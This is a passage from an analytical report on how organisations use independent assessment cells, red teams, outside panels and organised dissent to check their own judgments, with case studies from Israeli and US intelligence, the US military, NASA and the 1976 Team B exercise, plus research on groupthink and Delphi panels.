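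*Intelligence Supervision* (2024), from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, reviews a history of the Control Department by three intelligence veterans who had access to internal documents. Their account is less reassuring than Kuperwasser's. The department's purpose is to unsettle people, which strains its relations with researchers. It can then lose its place in the discussions where assessments take shape, and so be unable to react in time. Researchers also complain, sometimes fairly, that its criticism overlooks things they have already said or done. The department is tiny compared with the organisation it checks, and the growth of data has widened the gap. The veterans recommend more dialogue with researchers and conclude that the department works best when Aman's director trusts its head. If they are right, much of its influence depends on a personal relationship that ends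 when either officer changes post.

The department's best-known test came in the weeks before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a television report about a letter the department's head wrote that December. The officer recalled arguing that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, contrary to the accepted view that it wanted quiet in Gaza. He sent papers to decision-makers in the army and government on 21 and 26 September. He also argued this in person at an annual assessment meeting on the 26th and in front of Aman's director on the 27th.

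On this account, several parts of the design worked. The officer chose his own subject, wrote without needing permission and reached the people at the top, but none of them had to respond to him. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* reports that senior officials ignored both papers, and that the team had by then shrunk to a handful of people.

Evidence was another difficulty. The department's head could reach the top leadership, but his argument, as reported, was a general one about Hamas's motives, especially its fear of an agreement between Israel and Saudi Arabia. A sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, had more specific evidence but could not get it past sceptical superiors. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes the sergeant's email warning that a Hamas attack plan was no longer only on paper, and a lieutenant colonel's response to such warnings: "It sounds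 imaginary to me." The department head's letter, as reported, does not mention the sergeant's material.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) counts two documents from Aman and two from Shin Bet, the domestic security service, that had warned of a growing danger of war, with another due out on 8 October. A paper from the official contrarian may have looked like just another general warning.

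Readers also have good reason to discount dissent from an office whose job is to disagree. If it dissents as often in quiet months as before a war, the existence of a dissenting paper is no evidence that war is coming, and only the reasons in the paper can persuade a careful reader. For the same reason, one correct warning does not show that the office has good judgment. Showing that would require a count of its earlier warnings, including the false alarms.

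### Colby's challenge mechanism and the CIA Red Cell

The 1973 war surprised American intelligence too. William Colby had headed the American intelligence agencies, as director of central intelligence, for only a month. He told Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, that the agencies had failed more because they misinterpreted facts than because they lacked them, and that they needed some automatic way to challenge a consensus. Colby's staff recommended a mechanism outside the agencies. They added that everyone wanted one but would disagree about the details.

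The first small trial came in January 1974, when a staff member played devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. That November a review group interviewed current and former managers of analysis and set out the options. The smallest was a single challenger appointed when needed, the next was a panel of three or four eminent people, and the largest was a new office as big as the whole corps of national intelligence officers, the senior experts who oversaw joint estimates. The group observed that the managers were most willing to accept the options least likely to have any effect.

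The managers' objections were reasonable in themselves. Many papers had deadlines too short for a formal challenge. A person assigned to play a role drifts towards extreme positions, and everyone involved knows the person is playing a role (psychologists have since compared such role-players with sincere dissenters). A policymaker would not know what to do with a second answer that the agencies themselves did not believe. Several managers thought that challenge should happen much earlier, among the analysts writing the first draft.

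George Carver, who led the national intelligence officers, added that majorities are sometimes but not always wrong, and that his officers already made room for debate. Richard Shryock, the head of the review group, thought the managers had misunderstood the purpose. He saw the challenger's role as helping analysts notice what they had overlooked, and thought a different perspective mattered more for that than equal expertise.

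In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson, Colby's deputy for coordinating the agencies, sent him a compromise. Instead of creating a new office, it would let the holder of Carver's position appoint a senior officer as devil's advocate for a particular estimate. An appointment would normally be made only if the estimate was unusually important, its judgments were plainly controversial, or a mistake would do serious harm. The second condition suited the problem poorly, because an estimate is not controversial when everyone makes the same mistake. Colby was by then facing congressional investigations of the CIA, and there is no record that he made a decision.

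Consultation had gradually moved the mechanism from outside the agencies into the hands of the people it was supposed to check. (The better-known Team A/Team B exercise of 1976, in which outsiders wrote rival estimates of Soviet strength, had a separate origin.)

The CIA created a standing unit only after another disaster, the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two days after the attacks, its director, George Tenet, ordered the head of analysis to create a "red cell" that would think unconventionally, and it existed within days. Its papers are meant to provoke thought. One from March 2003 considered what would follow if Saddam Hussein accepted exile. Because the cell does not offer an authoritative assessment, it has less reason to fight with the analysts who do, but readers can also enjoy a paper and then set it aside. The cell had existed for a year when the agencies wrote their mistaken estimate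 on Iraq's weapons.

The WMD Commission, the presidential panel that investigated the Iraq estimate, praised the Red Cell, particularly for its work on Libya, but did not want to concentrate dissent in one place. In its chapter *Analysis* (2005), it warned that an office solely responsible for disagreeing would lose credibility, become an unattractive place to work and eventually develop biases of its own. It preferred to assign red-team work case by case and to train every analyst to question assumptions. The commission argued from experience and did not compare organisations with and without such an office. Israel's department has survived for about 50 years, so a loss of credibility evidently does not always lead to closure.

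The commission's main structural proposal addressed a different obstacle, lack of time. One Iraq analyst had been under such pressure to produce daily reports that he stopped reading incoming intelligence and left a junior colleague with no expertise in Iraqi weapons to pick out what looked interesting. The commission proposed a long-term analysis unit under the National Intelligence Council, the body responsible for joint estimates. At least half its members would come on assignment from the agencies, typically for two years, and then return to their old offices. Rotation was meant to keep the unit informed about current work and to spread its habits when members returned. It also means members know they will soon work again for the managers whose assessments they question.

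Outside experts would take part in the unit's projects. The commission also wanted the intelligence agencies to fund at least one non-profit research institute, largely free of their management, that could hire people unwilling to work for government pay. All the agencies could use its experts, so that none could be suspected of buying support for its own view. The commission suggested that several competing institutes might resist capture better than one.

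### Red teams in the US military

American commanders set up red teams after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for which planners had overestimated Iraqi security forces and failed to foresee an insurgency. The Army opened a school for the teams in 2004. In *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (Gerber 2026), a former member of the red team at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, describes the team's task as auditing the command's own reasoning. A wargame instead tests a plan against an enemy's moves, so a plan can do well in one and still depend on a false belief about an ally.

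FAS's *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations* quotes a non-binding 2016 doctrine note in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised that red teams should be "organizationally, physically, and intellectually separate" from intelligence staff. Even when both work on the same problem, different people should approve their reports. Armed Forces Journal's *A better way to use red teams* places a red team in an imaginary Arctic Command, where it reports to the chief of staff, a general who protects it from the rest of the headquarters. This gives the team a powerful patron in the middle of the organisation, but one who is also responsible for getting plans finished.

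Being separate did not give the red team influence. In 2013 Central Command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon fall. The red team disputed both assumptions. Planners recognised that the team might be right, but Gerber recalls that they had no procedure for preparing an alternative plan without an order, no incentive to complicate their work and no duty to show the alternatives to the commander. The Afghan government collapsed in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024. As a former member of the team, Gerber naturally remembers the cases in which it was right, but the lack of a procedure would have blocked its warnings whether or not they were correct.

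The teams then declined. Gerber reports that the Army closed its school in 2021 without naming a successor, and that many commands kept units that imitate the enemy but disbanded those that examined the commands' own plans. Armed Forces Journal's *Don't box in the red team* (2012) had warned that independent teams would disappear if doctrine defined red teaming mainly as imitating the enemy. Such imitation is useful, and much less awkward for commanders than having their own assumptions criticised. An organisation can therefore still have a "red team" long after it has stopped using one to examine its own plans.

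Proposals to revive red teams differ on where to place them. Gerber would give permanent teams to commands that plan continuously for major wars and use outside reviewers elsewhere. *Maximize Your Returns*, an article from the US Army War College, argues for placing trained red-team members in lower-level units, where they would see plans earlier. The two proposals are compatible, but neither would help much unless planners had to respond to the findings.

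### NASA after the loss of *Columbia*

Engineering organisations face the same choices, but their assessment cells can often run a test instead of arguing. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam.

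NASA had plenty of safety staff, and some of them attended the meetings at which engineers and managers discussed the foam strike on the shuttle Columbia. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they were passive and gave the engineers no channel for their concerns. When the engineers asked for images of the wing in orbit, managers refused because nobody had shown that the images were necessary, but the engineers needed the images to show this. A safety office with its own authority could have made the request itself.

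The board traced this passivity largely to money and authority. Safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their funding and could not carry out their own detailed analyses. The safety office at NASA's headquarters wrote policy but did not command the safety staff working on the shuttle. After the loss of the *Challenger* in 1986, an earlier commission had recommended a safety office with direct authority and its own resources. NASA created the office, so its organisation chart appeared to follow the advice, but it left the funding with the programmes and field centres.

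The board also found that NASA kept system safety, which had little effect on design, separate from mainstream engineering. NASA's safety staff therefore had neither financial independence from the programme nor close involvement in its technical decisions.

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on all waivers, which let the shuttle fly without meeting a requirement. It also wanted headquarters to take direct control of shuttle safety staff, with separate funding. Before the report came out, NASA had announced the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, a centrally funded group that draws specialists from across the agency and can take up a problem at any employee's request. The center runs its own tests and analyses, so it has independent evidence, which the safety staff lacked in 2003.

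NASA first gave the technical authority to the chief engineer, who delegated it to senior engineers paid from outside the shuttle programme. By 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, had moved it into the engineering departments of the field centres, which were closer to both the hardware and the programmes that used it.

A review before a shuttle launch in summer 2006 tested the new arrangements. The chief engineer and the head of safety both formally recorded that the shuttle should not fly, because more foam might break off. Griffin overruled them, and they did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight returned safely, but one safe flight is little evidence about a risk that might be one in a hundred. The improvement since 2003 was procedural, in that the objection reached the person making the decision before the launch,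 and he had to take responsibility for rejecting it.

### The Pentagon's operational test office

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has stronger legal protection than any of the cells described so far. Congress created it in 1983 because members did not trust the armed services to judge weapons they wanted to buy. In operational tests, ordinary troops use a weapon under realistic conditions. The services still run most of these tests, but the office approves the plans for major programmes and analyses the results.

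The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and must tell Congress the reasons for any removal. The director may communicate directly with the secretary of defense without anyone's approval, has a right to all the records the job requires, and reports to Congress every year. By law, a major programme may not move to full production until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works in combat conditions.

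This power makes the Pentagon wait for a report, but the Pentagon may go ahead even if the report is unfavourable. The power can also take effect very late. The F-35 fighter received approval for full production in March 2024, when its manufacturer had already delivered almost 1,000 aircraft under the rules for early production. By then a bad report could lead to expensive repairs but could hardly stop the programme.

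In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He wrote that an internal review had found duplicated and inessential work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. Critics in Congress replied that weaker testing would leave troops with faulty equipment. Some press reports linked the timing to the office's decision to oversee tests of Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system.

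An office can duplicate work that the services already do, and tests take time. But work that looks like duplication may be the independent measurement that justifies having the office. To tell wasteful duplication from independent measurement, Congress would need to know which analyses the office stopped doing and whether anyone without a stake in the programme now does them.

The episode also exposed a gap in the protections. The law requires a president to explain the dismissal of the director and requires that the director have enough staff. But it sets no number, so a secretary who could not easily silence the director could still halve the office by memorandum.

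### Distance and influence

| Design | Answers to | Chooses its own subjects? | Effect on a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Control Department | Director of military intelligence | Yes | Persuasion only |
| Colby's mechanism, in Wilson's version (never adopted) | Officer in charge of joint estimates | No, one estimate at a time | Written report to the director when the stakes are high |
| CIA Red Cell | CIA's head of analysis | Yes, over a wide range | Persuasion only |
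| WMD Commission's long-term unit (as proposed) | National Intelligence Council | Mostly, on long-term questions | Persuasion only |
| Military red team | Commander or chief of staff | Varies | Persuasion only |
| NASA Engineering and Safety Center | NASA headquarters | Yes, and any employee can ask | Advice backed by its own tests |
| Pentagon test office | Secretary of defense and Congress | Within the programmes it oversees | Full production must wait for its report |

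Separating an assessment cell from the unit it assesses protects the cell's judgment, because its members do not need the unit's approval for their next promotion and have not spent a year defending the plan. But separation also means they learn less, because people tell colleagues things that they would not tell an inspector. They may also have less influence, since managers more readily accept criticism from someone who understands their constraints.

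A flaw gets corrected only if the cell notices it, reports it and persuades someone to act, so the chance of a correction is the product of three probabilities:

P(correction) = P(notices) × P(reports, having noticed) × P(someone acts, having received the report)

Invented numbers for the battery company illustrate this. A cell inside the engineering department might notice 90% of serious flaws, report 30% of those frankly, and get action on 80% of its reports, so it would get about 22% of serious flaws corrected. A cell under the board, working from summaries, might notice 40%, report 90% of those frankly, and get action on half of its reports, which comes to 18%. The first cell fails mainly because it doesn't report frankly, and the second because it doesn't notice enough flaws, but their results are so close that moving the cell from one place to the other would achieve little.

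Suppose the board leaves its cell where it is, but gives it the raw test data and makes the engineers answer each finding in writing. If the cell then notices 70% of flaws and gets action on 70% of its reports, it corrects about 44% of flaws. Access to data and a duty to reply can therefore make up for much of the effectiveness a cell loses by being distant. The Pentagon's test office has a legal right to the data, and NASA's centre partly makes up for its distance by borrowing engineers who know the hardware. A cell that is too close is harder to fix, because the organisation cannot order a subordinate to stop worrying about a boss's opinion.

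A cell's position can also change without any formal decision. Members who stay for many years make friends in the assessed unit or hope for jobs there, and people may stop speaking freely to a cell that has won several public arguments. Rotating members slows both processes, but the cell loses experience.

### Signs that a cell is failing

Late invitations are usually the easiest sign to spot. The cell receives the plan on Thursday for a decision on Friday, when it is too late to change anything but the wording. In the discussions about Colby's proposal, some managers wanted the devil's advocate involved before drafting began, and others wanted a finished draft to criticise. Both have a point, because there is no argument to test before drafting, and the drafters are already committed to the plan afterwards. A cell can do both by reviewing the assumptions at the start and the evidence near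 the end. Managers can monitor late invitations by recording how many days before the decision the cell first sees each plan.

A cell may also receive summaries instead of raw data. During *Columbia*'s flight, engineers presented their analysis of the foam strike to a technical manager, who summarised it orally for the mission's managers. The accident board found that explanations and doubts tended to drop out as information moved up through NASA. A cell that sees only the final summary will judge it by its internal consistency, and may therefore accept a conclusion that is consistent but wrong.

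One remedy is to let the people who did the work speak at the meeting. *Improving the Quality and Use of Analysts and Analytics* (Levine, Cox and colleagues, 2020) recommends this for the Pentagon, after about 25 interviews and a review of 41 recent analyses. The recommendation is mainly meant to prevent misunderstandings, but it also lets a cell ask analysts directly where a number came from. The cell should also pick some of the records it examines, since the assessed unit may otherwise supply only its best ones.

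An assessment cell can appear to be working well even when its findings change nothing. It has staff, attends meetings and publishes papers that people call thought-provoking, but plans don't change. This happened to Central Command's red team in 2013 and, by the officer's own account, to the Control Department in September 2023. Wide distribution can make the problem worse, because each of 50 readers may assume that another will respond.

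Gerber proposes that red teams present their findings to the commander, and that planners record their reasons for rejecting any of them. American intelligence agencies have followed a similar rule since 2015, when a revised directive required analysts to state their main assumptions, present credible alternatives and document why they rejected them. A written record shows who rejected a finding and why, so someone can later check whether the reasons were good. Planners may still disagree with the red team, and busy ones can fill in a form without thinking.

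A low rate of changed plans does not prove failure, because a competent cell will find little to change in good plans, and managers are right to ignore a poor cell. To tell these cases apart, an organisation can wait a year or two, then ask someone who worked on neither the plan nor the criticism to check a sample of rejected findings against what happened.

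## Using outside experts and organised dissent against groupthink

An assessment cell may report to the right person and still share the assumptions of the people it checks, for example because they all trained in the same place. Organisations try to guard against this by bringing in outside experts or arranging for someone to disagree. Janis recommended both, but researchers have tested his theory of groupthink less than its fame suggests, and their results support only some parts of it.

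### The evidence for groupthink

Janis began with four failures: the neglect of Pearl Harbor's defences, the escalation of the Korean War, the Bay of Pigs landing and the escalation in Vietnam. He contrasted them with the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis, and later added the Watergate cover-up to the failures. Cases like these can suggest a theory but test it poorly, because someone who knows that a decision failed will easily find signs of bad discussion in the records. In *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review that also covers 11 laboratory studies, Esser (1998) reports that many later researchers re-examined the same cases.

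| Proposed cause of groupthink | Historical cases | Laboratory studies |
|---|---|---|
| A close-knit group | Did not predict groupthink | Weak, absent or opposite effects |
| A leader who pushes a preference | Among the best predictors | Mostly supported |
| No methodical procedure | Supported | Some support in three of four studies |
| Isolation from outsiders | Among the best predictors | One study, with mixed results |
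| Members with similar backgrounds | Among the best predictors | Not tested |
| Stress from an outside threat | Did not predict groupthink | A few studies suggest an effect |

In the most thorough study of historical cases, published in 1992, Tetlock and colleagues compared accounts of ten decisions with a standard description of groupthink. Their results matched Janis's classification of his own cases. But a group's closeness had little to do with whether its members sought agreement, while faults in its organisation and procedures were strongly linked to it. McCauley found that all eight decisions he examined came from close-knit groups, but only six showed groupthink.

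Researchers created close-knit groups in the laboratory by putting friends together or by falsely telling strangers that their personalities matched. Three such studies found less self-censorship in the close-knit groups, the opposite of what Janis predicted, perhaps because people find it easier to contradict a friend. The results for leaders fit his theory better. In four studies, groups with a domineering leader brought up fewer facts or considered fewer solutions.

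The symptoms of groupthink are hard to measure. One commercial questionnaire has five questions on each of the eight symptoms, but answers to questions about the same symptom were not very consistent, scoring between 0.02 and 0.46 on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Researchers also disagree about what would count as support for the theory. According to Esser, Aldag and Fuller's *Beyond Fiasco* (1993) would require a study to find every element of the theory, whereas Esser accepts an overall pattern. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, counted 24 variables in the model and found that researchers had adequately tested only a few.

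An organisation can still use the parts of Janis's theory that held up. It has no reason to discourage friendships at work, but its leaders should keep their preferences to themselves until others have spoken, and it should settle how a group will compare the alternatives before discussion begins. The jury that tried the carmaker John DeLorean for drug trafficking, one of the cases Esser reviews, met most of Janis's conditions for groupthink but deliberated methodically, and the researchers who studied it found none of the symptoms.

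### A procedure for an expert panel

If the home battery company wants an outside panel to judge whether its cells overheat, it should look for experts who don't need its business and whose training, data and employers all differ. A university chemist, a fire investigator with records of past fires and an insurance engineer with claims data would be unlikely to share the mistake about the sensors, and would not all rely on the company's test.

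A team benefits from mixed knowledge only if its members know who specialises in what, according to the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011). The organiser should therefore tell the panel which questions each member is qualified to answer. The council also observes that weather forecasters and expert bridge players are good at judging how certain they should be, because they quickly and repeatedly learn whether they were right. Experts who lack such feedback tend to be overconfident. A checkable record of past predictions is therefore a better qualification than a long career.

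The organiser then asks a question with a definite answer, such as the highest temperature a cell will reach in normal use. Before any discussion, each expert writes down an estimate, the reasons for it and the evidence that would change it. The organiser removes the names and sends all the estimates and reasons to the panel. The experts revise their estimates privately and explain any change. The final report gives the first and last estimates, and anyone who still disagrees can state their objection there in their own words.

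The formal version of this procedure is the Delphi method, which Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, list its four components. Members answer questionnaires privately, so nobody defers to rank. They answer more than once, so they can change their minds without embarrassment. The organiser summarises each round with an average or a median. The organiser also controls what members learn about the previous round, which may be the estimates, a summary of them or the arguments behind them. Earlier reviewers found that Delphi groups generally gave more accurate answers than ordinary discussion groups.

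In the traditional method, the rounds continue until the members agree. This gives stubborn members an advantage over tired ones, so it is safer to fix the number of rounds in advance. Anonymity also prevents members from taking a colleague's conflict of interest into account, so the organiser has to check for conflicts before the panel begins.

A group that has only one meeting can use the nominal group technique, which Sarver (2013) describes in *Countering Groupthink*. Members silently write down their ideas, present them, discuss them only for clarification, and then rank them. Members are not anonymous, but the first person to speak cannot influence the ideas that others write down.

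### How seeing other estimates changes a panel

The Delphi method lets experts learn from one another but also copy one another. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what happens when people see others' estimates without the reasons for them. They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, to estimate facts such as the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average on two of the six questions, every individual estimate on two others, and no estimates from others on the remaining two.

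When students could see others' estimates, their answers moved much closer together, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues also scored how centrally the true answer lay within the group's range, from 0 (outside the range) to 6 (in the very middle). Seeing others' estimates lowered this score by about one point, yet it made the students more confident than when they worked without this information.

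An identity that Lorenz and colleagues use explains how a group can converge without improving:

(average estimate − truth)² = average of (each estimate − truth)² − variance of the estimates

Suppose three experts estimate the peak temperature of a battery cell at 60, 90 and 120 degrees, and the true figure is 100. Their average is 90, so the panel's squared error is 100. After seeing one another's figures, they revise their estimates to 85, 90 and 95. The average squared error of the individuals falls from 700 to about 117, but the panel's average and squared error don't change. Someone who reads only the final estimates would also rule out 100 degrees, which was within the range of the first estimates.

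Gürçay and colleagues were surprised by the Zurich result and ran their own experiment with students in Pennsylvania. Each of its three conditions had 92 to 96 participants, who answered 16 questions twice. In one condition they worked alone. In the other two, groups of eight to ten discussed each question online for 90 seconds between estimates. The discussion groups made significantly better second estimates on 12 of the questions, while the people who worked alone did not improve on any. The estimates in the discussion groups also moved closer together on most questions.

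These results conflict less than they seem to. Students in Pennsylvania could exchange reasons, while those in Zurich saw only numbers. Gürçay and colleagues cite an earlier Delphi experiment in which groups given both reasons and statistics were more accurate than groups given statistics alone. The main tests in Pennsylvania also compared the errors of individuals, whereas Lorenz and colleagues measured the error of the group's average. Individual errors can fall even when the average does not improve, as in the example of the three experts. An organisation that intends to use a panel's combined estimate should therefore care more about the error of the average.

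Whether discussion improves the combined estimate depends partly on who changes their mind. In a model proposed by Gürçay and colleagues, people move towards the group's median, but less so if they are confident:

second estimate = (*c*/*n*) × own first estimate + (1 − *c*/*n*) × group median

Here *n* is the size of the group and *c* is the number of members the person expects to outperform. In a group of ten, someone who expects to outperform six others gives their own first estimate a weight of 60%. The most confident people therefore change their estimates least and have the most influence on the final average. This helps if they are also the most accurate, but Gürçay and colleagues note that several studies found only a weak connection between confidence and accuracy.

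A panel should therefore circulate reasons along with the numbers and keep the first estimates on record. The method of combining estimates also matters. In Zurich, the mean of the first guesses about murders was 838, because a few people guessed far too high. The median was 170, and the true number was 198.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

An organisation can also arrange for disagreement within the group, either by appointing a devil's advocate or by using dialectical inquiry. In dialectical inquiry, one subgroup draws up a plan, another draws up a rival based on opposite assumptions, and the two debate before settling on a joint recommendation. Researchers have compared both methods with consensus groups, which talk until they agree, and with an "expert" approach, in which decision-makers work from the staff's analysis and proposal.

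In a 1986 laboratory study, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan gave groups a business problem to solve using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or consensus. Judges rated the recommendations and assumptions of the devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry groups above those of the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to work together again.

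A later study, *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989), helps to explain the difference in quality. It compared the quality of each group's work with the average quality of its members' individual work. Groups that used either kind of organised dissent did significantly better than this average, but consensus groups did not.

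Researchers disagree on whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 groups and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer. This contradicts the 1986 result. The groups were divided by technique and by how complex their members' thinking was, so a few unusual groups could have changed the outcome. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments in which students and managers played a business game. Dialectical inquiry gave the best long-term planning and participants liked it most, contrary to earlier findings. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found clearer support for devil's advocacy over the expert approach than for dialectical inquiry.

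Organised dissent of either kind therefore usually leads to better decisions than none, at least in exercises with students and managers. But these studies do not show that acting out a disagreement works as well as having a real one. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, tested this directly, and describes one of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and saw arguments that they believed came from other members of their group but that the experimenters had written. Two of the supposed members always agreed with the participant that the award should be low. The third either agreed as well, sincerely argued for a high award, or made the same argument after the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

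Both kinds of dissenter used the same wording, so any difference in their effect had to come from what participants believed about them. Those who heard a devil's advocate mainly thought of more reasons for their original view, whereas a sincere dissenter did more to make people consider other possibilities. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested three versions of the devil's advocate role. Participants knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or did not know the advocate's own view. This time the researchers measured the quantity and quality of the solutions participants proposed, and the sincere dissenter outperformed all three versions.

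Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found much the same with 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. In some groups all members had favoured the same option beforehand, and in others one member had preferred a different option. Some groups of each type also used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to keep groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option.

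These findings are compatible with the business studies because the comparisons differ. A devil's advocate is better than no dissenter, but a sincere dissenter is better still. Nemeth suggests in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that this is partly because people cannot properly argue with someone who is only pretending to disagree. They have nobody to persuade, and the pretender will drop the point when the meeting ends.

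A manager should therefore first find out whether anyone already has doubts, for instance by collecting written opinions before the meeting, and give that person time to speak. If nobody does, the manager can assign someone the role of dissenter or invite outsiders who actually hold a different view. None of these experiments shows that sincere dissenters are right more often. Nemeth measures how widely other people think after hearing them, and she says that even a mistaken dissenter can free others to disagree.

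### Team A and Team B

In 1976 the American government tried sincere dissent from outside experts on one of its most important intelligence questions, the strength of Soviet nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders, believed the yearly estimates of those forces were too optimistic, and in August 1975 it asked President Ford for a rival analysis. Colby, still director of central intelligence, doubted that a temporary group could be more thorough than the agencies, according to the encyclopedia article *Team B*. He persuaded the board to examine the next estimate first. The board found weaknesses in it and asked again in April 1976, and Colby's successor, the future president George Bush, agreed.

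The agencies' own analysts became known as Team A. Three outside teams, collectively called Team B, had access to the same secret data. One studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another studied defences against low-flying aircraft, and the third studied what the Soviet leaders wanted. The third team, led by Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, caused the controversy. Its members and advisers included the retired general Daniel Graham, the former arms negotiator Paul Nitze, and Paul Wolfowitz, later deputy secretary of defense.

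Members of the advisory board, which had already concluded that the estimates were too low, helped select the teams. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* quotes the arms-control official Paul Warnke, who described the members of Pipes's team as "individuals who made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm". At their first meeting, on 18 August, they agreed to produce a "lawyer's brief" and agreed that the existing estimate wrongly assumed the Soviet military effort was basically defensive, according to the minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976).

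The minutes list three people who might criticise the team's draft. Two of them, Edward Teller and John Foster, belonged to the committee that had reviewed the estimates for the advisory board. Their approval would have looked like an outside check, but they had helped to start the exercise because they already found the estimates weak.

Pipes's team concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority over the United States and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It accused the agencies of "mirror imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear weapons as Americans did. It also thought analysts studied each Soviet weapon separately and paid too little attention to what Soviet officers wrote for one another.

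Much of the detail turned out to be wrong. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst who examined the declassified records for *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, concluded that virtually all the team's criticisms of the estimate were mistaken. For example, Anne Cahn, who wrote a history of the exercise, notes that the team expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had fewer than half that number.

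The team's defenders reply that the agencies had made mistakes of their own. Senator Malcolm Wallop argued in a separate statement in a Senate committee's review of the exercise, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), that the estimates had been too low for ten years. They had predicted first that the Soviet Union would not try to match the number of American missiles, and then that it would not greatly exceed that number. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable to choose sceptics for the team, because the aim was to find out whether the same data could support a different conclusion. He added that people who dislike a panel's findings will always call the panel biased.

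In *Team B*, Pipes (1986) described what amounts to groupthink among American scientists. He argued that they had excluded colleagues who disagreed with them, come to believe that nuclear weapons could only deter, and then ignored Soviet writers who said otherwise. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) defends Team B's diagnosis and says that analysts still make some of the same mistakes.

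If Wallop is right about the missile forecasts, the agencies needed a challenge. But Moynihan also said that the fair test of each side's argument was how well it predicted events, and Team B's detailed forecasts did badly on that test. An outside panel can be right that an estimate is too low and still replace it with one that is too high. If its members all expect the worst, they are well placed to notice that the original estimate is too low but poorly placed to notice that their own is too high.

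The Senate committee did not try to decide which side had judged the Soviet Union correctly. It approved of using outsiders, but found that the membership of Pipes's team had determined the result in advance. It thought the two technical teams had been more useful, because they and the agencies' analysts had learned from each other. The committee also pointed out that Team A's members came from across the agencies and disagreed widely. Senator Gary Hart noted that the Department of Defense had supplied more of them than the CIA.

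A lawyer's brief can be valuable in court, where each side presents one and a judge weighs them. In 1976, however, the agencies sometimes sent fairly junior specialists to argue with famous outsiders, and the public learned of both sides' arguments through leaks that the committee called garbled and one-sided.

### Choosing outsiders, and what they cannot do

Outsiders are independent of the organisation, but they may not be independent of one another or of the person who chose them. Adding more outsiders with the same outlook hardly helps, because their errors are correlated. The Senate committee recommended more closely supervised panels that represented a broad range of opinion. Pipes's team proposed bringing in a new set of outsiders about every two years, but changing the members does not help if the same people choose them for the same reasons.

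A manager can choose the panel more fairly by asking candidates for a rough written estimate before appointing anyone. If every candidate's figure is above the organisation's own, the panel needs someone whose figure is lower than the organisation's. The person who asked for the review should not have the final say over the panel's members. Moynihan's objection still partly applies, since a panel that represents every opinion may produce a vague compromise. When the disagreement is deep, the manager may do better to appoint two opposing panels with equal time and access and have a third party compare their arguments.

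Even well-chosen outsiders lack context. The battery panel's fire investigator may know a great deal about how cells burn, but not that the company changed its supplier in March. Outsiders also have other jobs. Pipes's team planned to finish its draft about five weeks after its first meeting, with most members working only part of the week. The Senate committee complained that the team spent much of its effort criticising old estimates instead of writing the alternative ones it had agreed to produce. An insider with no stake in the answer can help by finding and explaining records, as long as the outsiders decide what to ask for.

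A small field may not contain enough independent experts. If only a few dozen specialists understand a subject, many of them will have had the same teachers, worked for the same few employers and read one another's drafts. Anonymity does not work well because they can recognise one another's arguments. An organisation can look in neighbouring fields for people who can check part of the work. A statistician, for example, does not need to know much chemistry to see that twelve batteries are too few to reveal a rare fault. For questions that only specialists can answer, the report should include what the panel's members have in common. If the panel was unanimous but three of its five members studied under the same professor, both facts should appear in the same paragraph.

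## Removing the incentives evaluators share with those they assess

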